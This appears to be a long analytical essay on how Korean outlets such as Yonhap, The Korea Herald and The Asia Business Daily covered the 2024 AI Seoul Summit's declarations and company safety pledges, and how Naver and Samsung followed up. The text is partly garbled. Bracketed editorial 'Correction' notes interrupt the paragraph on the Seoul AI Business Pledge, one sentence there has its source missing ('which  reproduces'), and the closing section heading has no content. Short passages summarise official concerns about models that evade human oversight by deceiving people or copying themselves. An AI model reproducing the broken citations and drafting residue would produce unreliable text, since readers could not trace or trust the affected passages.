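# How the Korean press covered the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024

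## The summit, its five documents and the Korean outlets

The AI Seoul Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. Governments adopted three agreements there, and companies made two sets of voluntary promises. Samsung Electronics and the internet company Naver joined both sets. Korean newspapers therefore covered a diplomatic event in their own country and, often in the same article, promises by some of its largest firms.

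The summit was the second in a series that began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the need to cooperate on AI safety. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Seoul meeting as a "mini summit" with lower attendance. Heads of government met only online, on 21 May, in a session chaired by President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. A small group of company representatives joined them. Ministers met in person in Seoul the next day. The Korean foreign ministry held its own conference, the AI Global Forum, alongside the ministers' session, in the same place and with mostly the same participants. China was invited to the ministers' session but not to the leaders'.

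The Bletchley summit had been about safety. In his *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Yoon presented Seoul as a chance to widen the discussion to include innovation and inclusivity. CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that this diluted what had made the first summit distinctive. The wider agenda also makes the press coverage harder to judge. The Korean government had put growth and industry on the agenda, so a reporter who wrote about them in May 2024 was not necessarily ignoring it.

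### The five documents

Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration at the leaders' session on 21 May. The text, published in full in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), calls safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". It favours rules that scale with risk and work across borders, and supports the creation of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and study their risks. It recognises the "particular responsibility" of companies building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and notes what those companies had promised. Its verbs are "recognize", "support", "call for" and "strive", and it contains no deadlines for signatories and no enforcement clause,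 so it is a political statement rather than a treaty.

The Seoul Statement of Intent is an annex to the Declaration. It has the same signatories but covers a narrower subject, the science of AI safety. Its most concrete line is a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The signatories also intend to take steps towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety. These steps "may include" exchanging information about models, monitoring incidents and building evaluations together. As its title indicates, the statement is also non-binding. The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) is dated 21 May, so Korean reporters could read the exact English wording that day.

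On the same day the two host governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had accepted. This is the most demanding of the five documents. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI governance documents, calls the commitments "voluntary" and then asks for quite specific things:

- Each company publishes a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, due in France in early 2025.
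- It sets thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explains how it chose them, and checks whether a model has crossed them or is getting close.
- It explains how it will keep risks within the thresholds, and what it will do if a model reaches them. In the extreme case it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", namely when mitigations cannot keep risk below the thresholds.

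The last promise is stronger than anything the governments signed, but each company sets its own risk thresholds. Home governments contribute to them only "as appropriate", and the company assesses whether the remaining risk is low enough to proceed. Tech Monitor, a British trade publication, noted that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds. The precedent was also discouraging. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had yet to give the UK's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, the department replied that the Seoul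 agreements "speak for themselves". Sixteen companies had signed in May 2024, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists further signatories by February 2025.

Ministers from 27 countries, together with the EU, adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement on 22 May. China attended but did not sign. The statement covers the dangers of AI in more detail than the leaders did, singling out models that could meaningfully help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit. The other half covers access to AI resources for small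 firms, energy-saving chips, education, and the needs of developing countries. This statement too is a declaration of plans, without legal force.

The British announcement of the Ministerial Statement described a slightly stronger commitment than the statement contained. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds", whereas the ministers had written of a plan to identify thresholds and an ambition to draft proposals. The same press release quotes both hosts, whose remarks differed enough that journalists could have written rather different articles from it. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, talked about risk levels beyond which companies would not release a model, while her Korean counterpart, Lee Jong-ho, talked about cooperation between safety institutes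 and sharing successful uses of low-power AI chips.

The fifth document, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, came out at the AI Global Forum on 22 May with 14 companies behind it. Six were Korean: Samsung Electronics, Naver, the internet company Kakao, the telecoms operators KT and SK Telecom, and LG AI Research. The text in 

[Correction: the unfinished sentence just above, beginning "The text in", is a drafting error and should be deleted. The paragraph continues here.]

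The pledge, which  reproduces, follows the Declaration's three goals.

[Correction: the source marker in the sentence above has a stray quotation mark before "S4", which should be removed.]

In the pledge, companies promise safety research, internal risk management and work on labelling AI-generated content. They also promise continued investment, help for start-ups, training programmes, and services for vulnerable groups. The pledge "recognizes" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments but omits their core elements, which are thresholds, a framework to publish by a given date and a promise to hold back a model. It also sets no penalty for a company that falls short. Eight companies signed both documents, which makes the two easy to confuse.

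| | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Seoul AI Business Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 21 May 2024 | 22 May 2024, at the AI Global Forum |
| Original signatories | 16 companies | 14 companies |
| Korean signatories | Naver, Samsung Electronics | Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Naver, Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom |
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier AI | Responsible AI, investment and wider access |
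| Framework to publish | Yes, before the French summit | No |
| Risk thresholds | Yes, set by each company | No |
| Promise not to develop or deploy | Yes, if mitigations cannot keep risk below the thresholds | No |

### The outlets and their English

Yonhap is South Korea's main news agency, and other outlets reprint its copy. The Korea Herald and The Korea Times are English-language dailies. Korea JoongAng Daily is the English-language sister of the JoongAng Ilbo, a large national newspaper. The Asia Business Daily is a Korean-language business paper that also publishes in English.

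These outlets are not five independent sources. The Korea Herald's *14 global tech giants adopt pledge on 'responsible' AI development* opens in almost the same words as The Assam Tribune's *14 global tech giants adopt pledge on responsible development of AI*, and the Indian paper credits Yonhap. Both papers most likely used the news agency's copy, in which case Yonhap chose what to put first.

Translation also makes names inconsistent. The Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'* refers to a "Business Pledge" in its headline and a "Corporate Pledge" in its first sentence. Elsewhere the newspaper calls the Statement of Intent the "Seoul Intentions". It also places the forum at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, while The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul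 forum* (2024) places it at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, a separate body with a very similar Korean name. Some Korean publishers warn readers about translation errors. BizHankook's *The Reasons Behind Growing Criticism of the “Ambiguous” AI Framework Act*, a later article on Korea's AI law, carries a notice that it was translated by AI and may contain errors. An odd word in an English edition is therefore weak evidence of how an editor saw the summit. Omissions and the order of facts are better evidence, though an English edition may also cut or rearrange the Korean original.

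Most Koreans would have seen news of the summit in Korean, often on a portal. *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* (Kim and Jung, 2025) cites a survey in which 69% of Korean users reached news through search engines and aggregators, compared with 33% across 46 countries, and names Naver and Kakao as the dominant local platforms. Both companies signed the Business Pledge, so they were distributing news about a summit in which they were involved. That is a reason to examine how the portals displayed summit news, but it is not evidence that they interfered with it.

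### What studies of Korean AI coverage have measured

In *Frame Analysis of News Reports on AI*, Choi and Cho (2024) counted frames, the angles from which reports present events, in Korean AI news more generally. They used BIGKinds, the Korea Press Foundation's news archive, to collect 1,157 articles with "AI" in the headline, published in 11 national dailies between 30 November 2022 and 30 June 2023. They took every third article and analysed 338 after removing duplicates and unavailable texts. An economic or industrial frame led in 48.2% of headlines and 53.0% of article texts, while a frame of law, institutions and policy led in 13.9% of headlines and 17.8% of texts.

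The coders judged 91.1% of the texts neutral in tone, 7.4% negative and 1.5% positive. By their definitions, then, coverage of AI as an industry was common but not openly enthusiastic. Choi and Cho also compared texts from before and after 29 March 2023, when Elon Musk and a number of researchers called for a pause in AI development. The share of texts with a legal or policy frame rose from 14.3% to 19.8%, while the share with an economic frame fell from 57.1% to 50.5%.

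Coverage also differs with a newspaper's politics. Chang (2024), in *Does the Media’s Partisanship Influence News Coverage on Artificial Intelligence Issues?*, found that conservative coverage mostly stressed the benefits of AI, while progressive coverage more often stressed side effects, ethics and legislation. Dolan (2025) explains in *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds* that Chang compared 584 articles from the conservative Chosun Ilbo and the progressive Hankyoreh over the same seven months, sorting them mainly into "development" and "crisis" frames. Both newspapers are also among Choi and Cho's eleven. Chang found a clear divide and Choi and Cho found overwhelming neutrality, probably partly because the two studies gave their coders different categories.

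Only Kim and Jung's data extend to the summit. They gathered 56,468 articles mentioning generative AI from 115 outlets on Naver, dated January 2023 to June 2024, and used software to group 1.78 million sentences by topic. The six largest topics all concerned business, technology or investment, with one devoted to the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, but together they made up only about 12% of the sentences. The study is also poorly suited to measuring coverage of the dangers that the ministers described in Seoul. Kim and Jung compared the news with a list of 22 risks that has no entry for chemical or biological weapons, defines "misuse" largely as plagiarism and cheating, and includes human control of AI only within a broad item on governance.

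None of these studies examines coverage of the summit separately. The samples used by Choi and Cho and by Chang end almost a year before it, and Kim and Jung group the articles from May 2024 with the rest. Individual summit articles can show that a frame appeared, and comparing them with the documents can show what a reporter left out, but not how common such frames or omissions were across the Korean press.

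## Reporting on the governments' declarations

On Monday 20 May 2024, the day before the summit opened, President Yoon's third deputy national security adviser, Wang Yun-jong, and his senior secretary for science and technology, Park Sang-ook, briefed reporters at the presidential office in Seoul. Colleagues added details anonymously. Much of the Korean papers' coverage before the summit came from this briefing.

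### The previews

Four outlets each emphasized something different. The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office: "AI Summit Lays Foundation for AI G3 Nation Leap"* took its headline from Park, who expected the summit to help Korea become an "AI G3" country, one of the top three in the world. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*, also carried by the portal Daum News, opened with the risks of AI and put Park's remark further down. The Korea Herald's *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable* (Son, 2024) led with an unnamed official's comment that the AI divide with poorer countries was on the agenda. The Korea Times's *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (Nam, 2024) called the summit "a stage of competition" between countries that wanted to lead the writing of AI rules. It was also the only one of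 the four articles to describe the competitors, reporting that the EU had just passed its AI Act, the US was issuing executive orders, and China had proposed its own governance scheme.

So reporters had some freedom to choose an angle, but they made little use of other sources. The only outside source quoted in the four articles is a World Economic Forum post, from which Son took two words. None of the reporters asked how far Korea was from third place, although the South Korean government had published a relevant figure less than four weeks earlier. Its *AI-반도체 이니셔티브(안)* (2024), a plan for AI and semiconductors, cites a British index that ranked Korea sixth in 2023 and concedes that the technology gap with the US had started to widen again.

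The other main material for previews was a joint article by Yoon and Sunak, which ran on 20 May in the JoongAng Ilbo and the British newspaper i. Korea JoongAng Daily gave the article's topic as "Only global AI standards can stop a race to the bottom". The paper also quoted the phrase "race to the bottom" from the body of the article, along with a promise to ask companies "to do more to show how they assess and respond to risk".

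The phrase is missing from The Asia Business Daily's *Joint Op-Ed Ahead of AI Seoul Summit*, a summary of the same article, and so is the idea of global standards. The summary starts with innovation, which governments could promote partly by "refraining from excessive regulation on startups". Korea JoongAng Daily left that part out. The Asia Business Daily did include the plan to urge companies to evaluate risks, as the second principle. It labelled its English text as an AI-assisted translation, which might explain clumsy wording but is unlikely to explain a missing argument. The warning was not hard to find, since Yonhap quoted it in a report that Lokmat Times carried in India. The British technology site DIGIT quoted a different warning, about "deliberate misuse from those who mean to do us harm". In the article, the two leaders wanted both to press companies harder and to have regulators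 hold back. A reader of The Asia Business Daily would have seen both wishes, but a reader of Korea JoongAng Daily would have thought the leaders mainly wanted to press companies.

The Asia Business Daily was the only outlet to lower expectations. Its article *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'* reported that the event would be smaller than the Bletchley summit because the leaders were meeting by video, and would probably attract less attention because France was planning a full in-person summit. Geoffrey Hinton, often called a godfather of AI, had reportedly declined because an injury made flying difficult. Mozilla's head of public policy planned to focus on the Paris summit instead.

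The Korean government had first described the event in similarly modest terms. *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), a release issued by South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT just after Bletchley, called it a "mini virtual summit". It was to be an interim review that would discuss agenda items for "the second summit", so at that point the ministry did not count Seoul as the second summit. None of the six previews mentioned this. Wang told reporters that hosting the event showed that the world had recognised Yoon's digital initiatives and the strength of Korean companies.

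### Three reports of the Seoul Declaration

The leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration on the evening of 21 May, Korean time. The Korea Herald's report reached portal readers through Daum News as *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (2024). Korea JoongAng Daily covered the same session in *Global tech giants pledge safety commitments at AI summit in Seoul*, also on Daum News, and The Asia Business Daily in *President Yoon: "Safe, Innovative, and Inclusive AI Ecosystem is Important"*. Leaving aside quotations from the documents, these are the people and offices that each report quoted on the summit:

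| Report | Officials | Executives | Independent critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Korea Herald | None by name; the presidential office | 2 (Samsung's chairman, Naver's founder) | 0 |
| Korea JoongAng Daily | 3 (Yoon, Sunak, science minister Lee Jong-ho) | 0 | 0 |
| The Asia Business Daily | 1 (Yoon); the presidential office | 0 | 0 |

The Korea Herald reported executives' remarks second-hand, crediting them to Samsung and Naver, which had passed on what their leaders said in a video meeting. Korea JoongAng Daily twice cited the British government as its source on the companies' commitments, and The Asia Business Daily relied on a written briefing by Yoon's spokesperson, Kim Soo-kyung.

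Some of this was unavoidable because the session was closed and online, so reporters could not ask the German chancellor in person what he thought of the text. But they could easily have found a critic. On the day of the briefing, six Korean civic groups called for binding rules in a statement with an English version, Minbyun's *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Washington Times (2024), reporting from Seoul on 22 May, said in its first sentence that critics thought the voluntary commitments fell far short.

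The absence of other voices mattered most for the presidential office's claims about the summit's importance. The Asia Business Daily reported three such claims with proper attribution but did not test them. Yoon said that the Declaration raised to summit level what had been a ministerial agreement at Bletchley. His office added that the agenda had grown beyond safety to cover innovation and inclusion, and that the AI summit was now the only summit-level platform for discussing AI governance comprehensively.

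The first claim is accurate, but it omits an important change. Leaders had also met at Bletchley, where Yoon joined by video, but that session ended in a chair's statement, which the leaders acknowledge in the opening paragraph of the Seoul Statement of Intent. The Seoul Declaration was a joint text, but the number of countries behind the text had fallen from 28 at Bletchley to ten, and China was no longer among them. The Korea Herald gave the Bletchley figure and named the countries at the Seoul session, but did not compare them. It wrote, without attributing the view to a source, that the summit "marked a significant advancement from the previous year".

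It is broadly true that the agenda grew, though inclusion was not entirely new. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* points out that the Bletchley Declaration had already noted the importance of inclusive action on AI safety. Wang said that the agenda had grown at Monday's briefing, Yoon said so in his opening remarks on Tuesday, and the science minister did the same when he welcomed his colleagues on Wednesday. Korea JoongAng Daily reported widening the agenda as something that "Seoul aimed" to do. Maeil Business Newspaper, one of Korea's main business dailies, called the wider consensus the summit's "biggest achievement" in *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit*, but gave no source. Whether the wider agenda was a better one is a separate question. According to CSIS, sceptics had suggested as late as April, before any of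 these reports appeared, that Seoul would be a diminished and largely irrelevant successor to Bletchley.

The claim about the "only" summit-level platform is questionable because the G7 countries had their own programme on AI rules, the Hiroshima Process. The Asia Business Daily had mentioned that programme's code of conduct a few paragraphs earlier. The claim may still be true if the Hiroshima Process does not count as "comprehensive", but the newspaper did not discuss this.

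The Seoul Statement of Intent got much less space. The Korea Herald did not mention it. Korea JoongAng Daily gave it two accurate sentences, and The Asia Business Daily named it and listed cooperation between safety institutes among the contents of the Declaration. The limited coverage is a little surprising because CSIS counted the growth of these institutes and the agreement that they would cooperate as a network among the summit's most substantive results.

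Maeil Business Newspaper wrote more about the institutes but seriously misreported what had been agreed. It said that, with agreement reached on safety research centres, the distribution of AI services that could spread misinformation on a large scale or be used for fraud "will be completely halted", and that services making biased decisions would probably disappear as well. The signatories had agreed only on an ambition for a network and some possible joint work. The same article quotes a British press release closely enough to reproduce its typing error. The UK government had written that the Declaration "recognises safety, innovation and inclusivity and interrelated goals", where the second "and" should be "as". The false claim about AI services appears in a passage that cites no source, which is a reason to doubt that reliance on official material was the main weakness of this coverage.

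### Low-power chips and "28 countries"

The Asia Business Daily began the headline of its report on the Seoul Ministerial Statement with *"Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*, then attributed the adoption to "28 Countries".

The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), reproduced in full in "The World and Japan" Database, has 19 numbered paragraphs. Low-power chips appear only at the end of paragraph 2.4, where the ministers encourage companies to use resource-efficient AI and give "applying low-power AI chips" and green data centres as examples. Severe risks from frontier AI take up much of four paragraphs. The Asia Business Daily summed up the statement in four points, one of which was the chips. Its only point on safety was the need to prepare for all kinds of AI risk, and it did not mention thresholds,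 chemical and biological weapons or models that evade human oversight.

The science ministry had encouraged this reading. Yonhap's report, which the Philippine News Agency carried as *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024), cites the ministry in its second paragraph as saying that the statement includes "South Korea's vision" for low-power chips. The Korea Herald printed much the same description without attribution, and it also appears in the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*. The statement itself mentions the chips but not a Korean vision for them.

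Lee Jong-ho had been promoting these chips since Bletchley, where, by his ministry's account, many delegates showed interest. The April plan for AI and semiconductors made them the centre of industrial policy, with Korea to become first in the world in low-power AI chips and thereby one of the top three countries in AI. The plan also gave a serious reason for wanting them, a forecast that data centres' electricity demand could rise from 460 terawatt-hours in 2022 to as much as 1,050 in 2026, about as much as Japan uses. A business paper had good reason to be interested, but it could have told readers that the phrase in its headline matched a national sales strategy.

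British coverage also relied on officials. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* both led with thresholds. The phrase "red lines" overstates what the ministers agreed even more than the government's release did. Computer Weekly's choice of lead was closer to the emphasis of the ministers' text, but each outlet had followed its own government's emphasis.

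The figure in the Korean headline is wrong. Twenty-seven countries and the EU adopted the statement, and Lee himself used that wording in the British release. Yonhap wrote "28 countries and international organizations", which is correct if 28 is the total, and the headline's "28 Countries" probably comes from shortening a similar phrase. The number of countries that took part in the session was not 28 either. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 19 governments as main participants and leaves out nine of the countries that adopted the statement. The error matters only because 28 was also the number of countries at Bletchley. A reader who remembered that could easily have assumed that the same group, including China, had signed again.

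The Asia Business Daily ended its report by quoting the two Korean ministers. Lee hoped to carry the results of Bletchley and Seoul to France and create a "Seoul Effect", meaning that the world would pool its capabilities to achieve safety, innovation and inclusion. He was most likely echoing his co-chair, Michelle Donelan, who spoke of a "Bletchley Effect" in the British release that day. Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yeol went further and credited the Statement of Intent with "concrete action plans on safety". That is a strong term for a list of possible steps, but the newspaper did not question it.

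### China's missing signature

Before the summit, Korean reporters followed China's position quite closely. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the hosts had invited China to the ministers' session but not the leaders', and both Nam and Son reported that Beijing had accepted. The Asia Business Daily quoted an official as saying that invitations to the leaders' session had been "discussed mainly among those who attended last year's summit". That does not fully explain why China was left out, since it had attended Bletchley and signed the declaration there. The hosts were repeating the arrangement at Bletchley, where, according to CSIS, China had also been invited only to the ministerial meeting.

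On the day of the meeting, The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT* listed China among the countries attending. But The Asia Business Daily, Yonhap and The Korea Herald did not mention China in their reports on the adopted statement, so readers could not learn from those reports that China had attended but not signed, or why.

The official announcements made it easy to miss that China had not signed the ministerial statement. The British government devoted a paragraph to China's in-person attendance and participation in the discussions, but did not mention that China was missing from the list of signatories. Japan's ministry listed the participants and the countries that adopted the statement in the same notice, so readers could see the difference by comparing the lists. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada wrongly wrote that Chinese representatives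 had signed the statement.

In September 2024 Seoul hosted another summit, on military AI, where some 60 countries backed a "blueprint for action" and about 30 governments that had sent representatives did not. The German broadcaster DW led its report, *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024), with China's decision not to back the blueprint. The Korean reports in May left out a similar fact, that China had not signed, although DW is not a Korean outlet and weapons are a more obvious subject for such a headline than safety testing.

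## Reporting on the companies' pledges

The Chinese government signed none of the Seoul agreements, but a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Korea JoongAng Daily reported on 21 May 2024 that the 16 signatories included companies from the US and China, "the world's two biggest AI powers". Its article opened with the companies' commitments and mentioned the Seoul Declaration much further down. The Korea Herald left the commitments out of its main report.

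### The promise not to develop or deploy

The clause about stopping work on a model is a good test of the coverage because it is short and a small change alters its meaning. Companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. In the text archived by AGORA, the thresholds are for severe risks in general, not one kind of danger. Companies should also give specific examples of situations they would find intolerable, and whether a model has crossed a threshold should be checkable.

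Korea JoongAng Daily quoted the clause with its condition, after explaining that the companies' own frameworks would outline when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". Readers learned that a company might have to abandon a model and could infer that the company would decide when. The paper did not mention that the commitments were voluntary or that the frameworks were due before the French summit. It repeated the British government's account and Sunak's assurance that the commitments would "ensure" transparency and accountability, without including a second opinion.

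A day later The Korea Times covered the clause in one sentence, writing that companies would not develop highly advanced AI "that cannot be controlled by humans" if they could not mitigate the risks. This wording limits the promise to AI that humans cannot control. The commitments also apply to a model that obeys its users perfectly but can guide one of them through making a nerve agent. A company that counts this as an intolerable risk has to hold the model back if its safeguards fail. The sentence also omits that the promise covered releasing a model as well as building one, and it leaves out the risk thresholds, which companies set for themselves.

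The Korea Herald published its main report on the afternoon of 22 May, when the commitments were already public. It wrote under the headline that the heads of Samsung and Naver had pledged "to enhance safety of AI innovation", but it was referring to their speeches. The paper reported that Samsung's chairman wanted safe and inclusive AI, and that Naver planned to publish a safety framework in June. It did not connect that framework with a promise to two governments, or suggest that either company had agreed to hold back a dangerous model under any circumstances.

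### Coverage of the business pledge

The Korea Times distinguished between the two company documents, giving the name, date and number of signatories of each. It quoted the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, calling the Seoul AI Business Pledge "a voluntary commitment", and wrote that the pledge "aligns with" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The phrase has some basis, since the pledge refers to the commitments and its signatories promise work "in line with" them. But a reader could easily have concluded that all 14 companies that signed the pledge had agreed not to develop certain models, when only two of the six Korean signatories, Samsung and Naver, had done so.

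The Asia Business Daily avoided that confusion by not mentioning the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in its article on the pledge. It listed the six Korean companies first and highlighted watermarks and cooperation with safety institutes. Much of the rest of the article was about two keynote speakers. The computer scientist Andrew Ng played music he had composed with AI, and the robotics pioneer Marc Raibert said he hoped for a society in which people and robots would dance together.

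Both papers reported the pledge on watermarks as firmer than it was. They wrote that companies would implement measures to identify AI-generated content, but in the text reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), companies only "will work towards the development of methodologies where appropriate, such as watermarking". The Korea Times also reported a promise to "reduce the use of AI-generated content" to prevent misinformation, but the companies had promised only to pursue measures against the use of such content for misinformation.

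The Asia Business Daily quoted the minister as saying "We will also launch AI services for socially vulnerable groups" and promising to train specialists. Both promises are in the companies' text, where "we" means the companies. Lee was most likely summarising the pledge on their behalf, but readers of the English article would have taken the promises for government programmes and had no reason to ask Kakao or KT later what had become of them.

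The Korea Herald ran only a short item on the pledge, apparently taken from agency copy. Neither of the two longer articles mentioned that companies faced no penalty for breaking their promises.

### Two speeches and their sources

Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, and Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, spoke at the leaders' closed online session. The Korea Herald credited the companies for its quotations from the two men, but The Korea Times printed some of the same English sentences from Lee Jae-yong without saying where it got them.

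The Asia Business Daily's *JY Attending AI Seoul Summit* and Maeil Business Newspaper's *Samsung chief vows for support for safe, inclusive AI development* (2024) also cited no source for the speech. Both covered its points in nearly the same order: the responsible use of AI, Samsung's support for engineers and young people, its energy-saving chips, and a closing appeal on behalf of the next generation. The Asia Business Daily added Lee's management philosophy, that "people must be at the center of technology". Maeil Business Newspaper finished with Samsung's annual AI conference and its "AI for all" technologies. The chips were a natural subject for a business reporter, especially as the science ministry was promoting the same kind of product that week, but none of the four reports of the speech mentioned that Samsung had just signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the only thing it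 did in Seoul that anyone could check later.

The coverage of Naver can be compared with the company's press release of 22 May, which sets out the founder's argument, quotes a novel, announces a safety framework for June and ends with a paragraph of background on the summit. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June* has the same parts in much the same order but does not credit the company. Its background paragraph repeats the release's list of participants and reference to "comprehensive discussions".

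Yonhap's report, which ran in The Korea Times as *Naver founder calls for different AI models to reflect cultural diversity* (2024), attributed the speech to Naver in the first sentence. But it described the coming framework as part of efforts "to enhance innovation and inclusiveness", a phrase The Korea Herald also used. Naver's English release called it a "more specific AI safety practice framework". Both reports mentioned innovation and inclusiveness, two of the summit's three themes, in place of the third, safety, perhaps because the Korean release was worded differently.

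### Lee Hae-jin's argument for sovereign AI

Lee's argument deserves more attention than the reports gave it, partly because he used the word "safety" in an unusual way. He said that a search engine shows many results and lets the user choose, while an AI model usually gives one answer, which is especially likely to influence children and teenagers. He argued that if a handful of models dominate, their answers will shape what people believe about history and culture, so safety requires many models that understand different regions. He said Naver would help countries build their own "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls and that reflects its language and culture.

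The first half of this argument is plausible, since a model trained mostly on English text could well give a Korean child a thin or foreign account of Korean history. The second half is weaker, because having many models in the world doesn't necessarily give each user many views. A child who relies on a single national model still gets one answer, and a government with control over that model might prefer it that way. Lee's own quotation, "Who controls the past controls the future", illustrates the problem, since in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* it is the slogan of a ruling party that rewrites its own country's history. None of the reports named the novel or put the argument to anyone outside Naver.

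The argument also suited Naver's business. If having more regional models makes AI safer, a company that builds them improves safety by winning customers. In July 2024 Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, told a business forum that the company would use its experience to help other countries obtain sovereign AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Choi Su-yeon, Naver CEO, "Collaborating with Various Companies"*, she saw a leading role for Korea in non-English-speaking markets because it was practically the only Asian country besides China to have built a very large model around its own language and used it across services. Readers needed to know about this commercial interest to judge Lee's concern, though it does not make the concern insincere. The May reports included his offer to help other countries but did not explain that it was a business plan.

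By 2026 sovereign AI was also central to government strategy. An opinion piece in Herald Business described a state project to fund a Korean foundation model, with more than 200 billion won in public money for the final selection. Naver's cloud subsidiary had already been eliminated.

### What the two companies published

Naver published its *AI Safety Framework* on 17 June 2024, almost eight months before the French summit. The framework covers two kinds of danger, loss of control and misuse. It defines loss of control as AI "causing severe disempowerment of the human species". Naver said it aimed to assess its most capable systems for this risk every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. For misuse, such as making biochemical weapons, Naver sorts systems by purpose and by how much they need safeguards. For a special-purpose system with a high need for safeguards,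 the instruction is "Do not deploy AI systems".

Naver's framework covers close to half of the promise made in Seoul. It has no rule for halting development, and it doesn't define how much risk is too much, although the sixfold increase triggers a new assessment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from an American organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for nine elements in the policies of twelve companies and found five in Naver's. The missing four included thresholds for dangerous capabilities and a condition for stopping development. Naver's policy was also the only one of the twelve that didn't address preventing the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

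*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Naver got 10%, ahead of only Cohere. The standard was deliberately high, and the leader, Anthropic, got 34%. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a thin document would do badly. Still, Naver was below the overall median of 18%, and came close to the median only on governance.

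In July 2026 Naver replaced this approach with one built around its services. Its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) has nine risk categories, one for each pairing of three groups to protect (users, the public and the "AI service ecosystem") with three values (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination). Additions include a dedicated safety centre and regular public progress reports, but loss of control is no longer a category. For the highest level of risk, Naver now requires an impact assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards, whereas the old grid prohibited deployment. Naver still checks whether a service meets its safety standards, but does not state what happens if the service fails.

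The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why. Naver said it moved from models to services because it now combines several models in one product and because the same model can carry different risks in different uses. It did not explain why it dropped loss of control as a risk.

Samsung published much less. Its five-page *AI Safety Framework* concerns AI that runs on consumer devices. It describes checks on data, tests for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and a "red team" that attacks models to find weaknesses. If developers find a problem in testing, they may retrain the model or choose a safer one.

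| Promised in Seoul | Naver, 2024 | Naver, 2026 | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on severe risks | Yes | No, service risks in general | No, on-device AI in general |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | No | No | No |
| Condition for not deploying | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Condition for not developing | No | No | No |

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Naver's framework among the published company policies and mentions Samsung's separately, as an "on-device" framework. Stelling and colleagues did not assess Samsung. Samsung could argue that its on-device models are exempt, because the commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and a model small enough to run on a phone does not. But it had promised to publish a framework focused on severe risks.

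Samsung writes on its *AI Ethics* page, updated in June 2026, that it joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge and fulfilled its commitments under it, "including the announcement of its AI Safety Framework", around the Paris summit in February 2025. But the promise to publish a framework by that summit came from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Samsung does not name on the page.

### The follow-up in the Korean press

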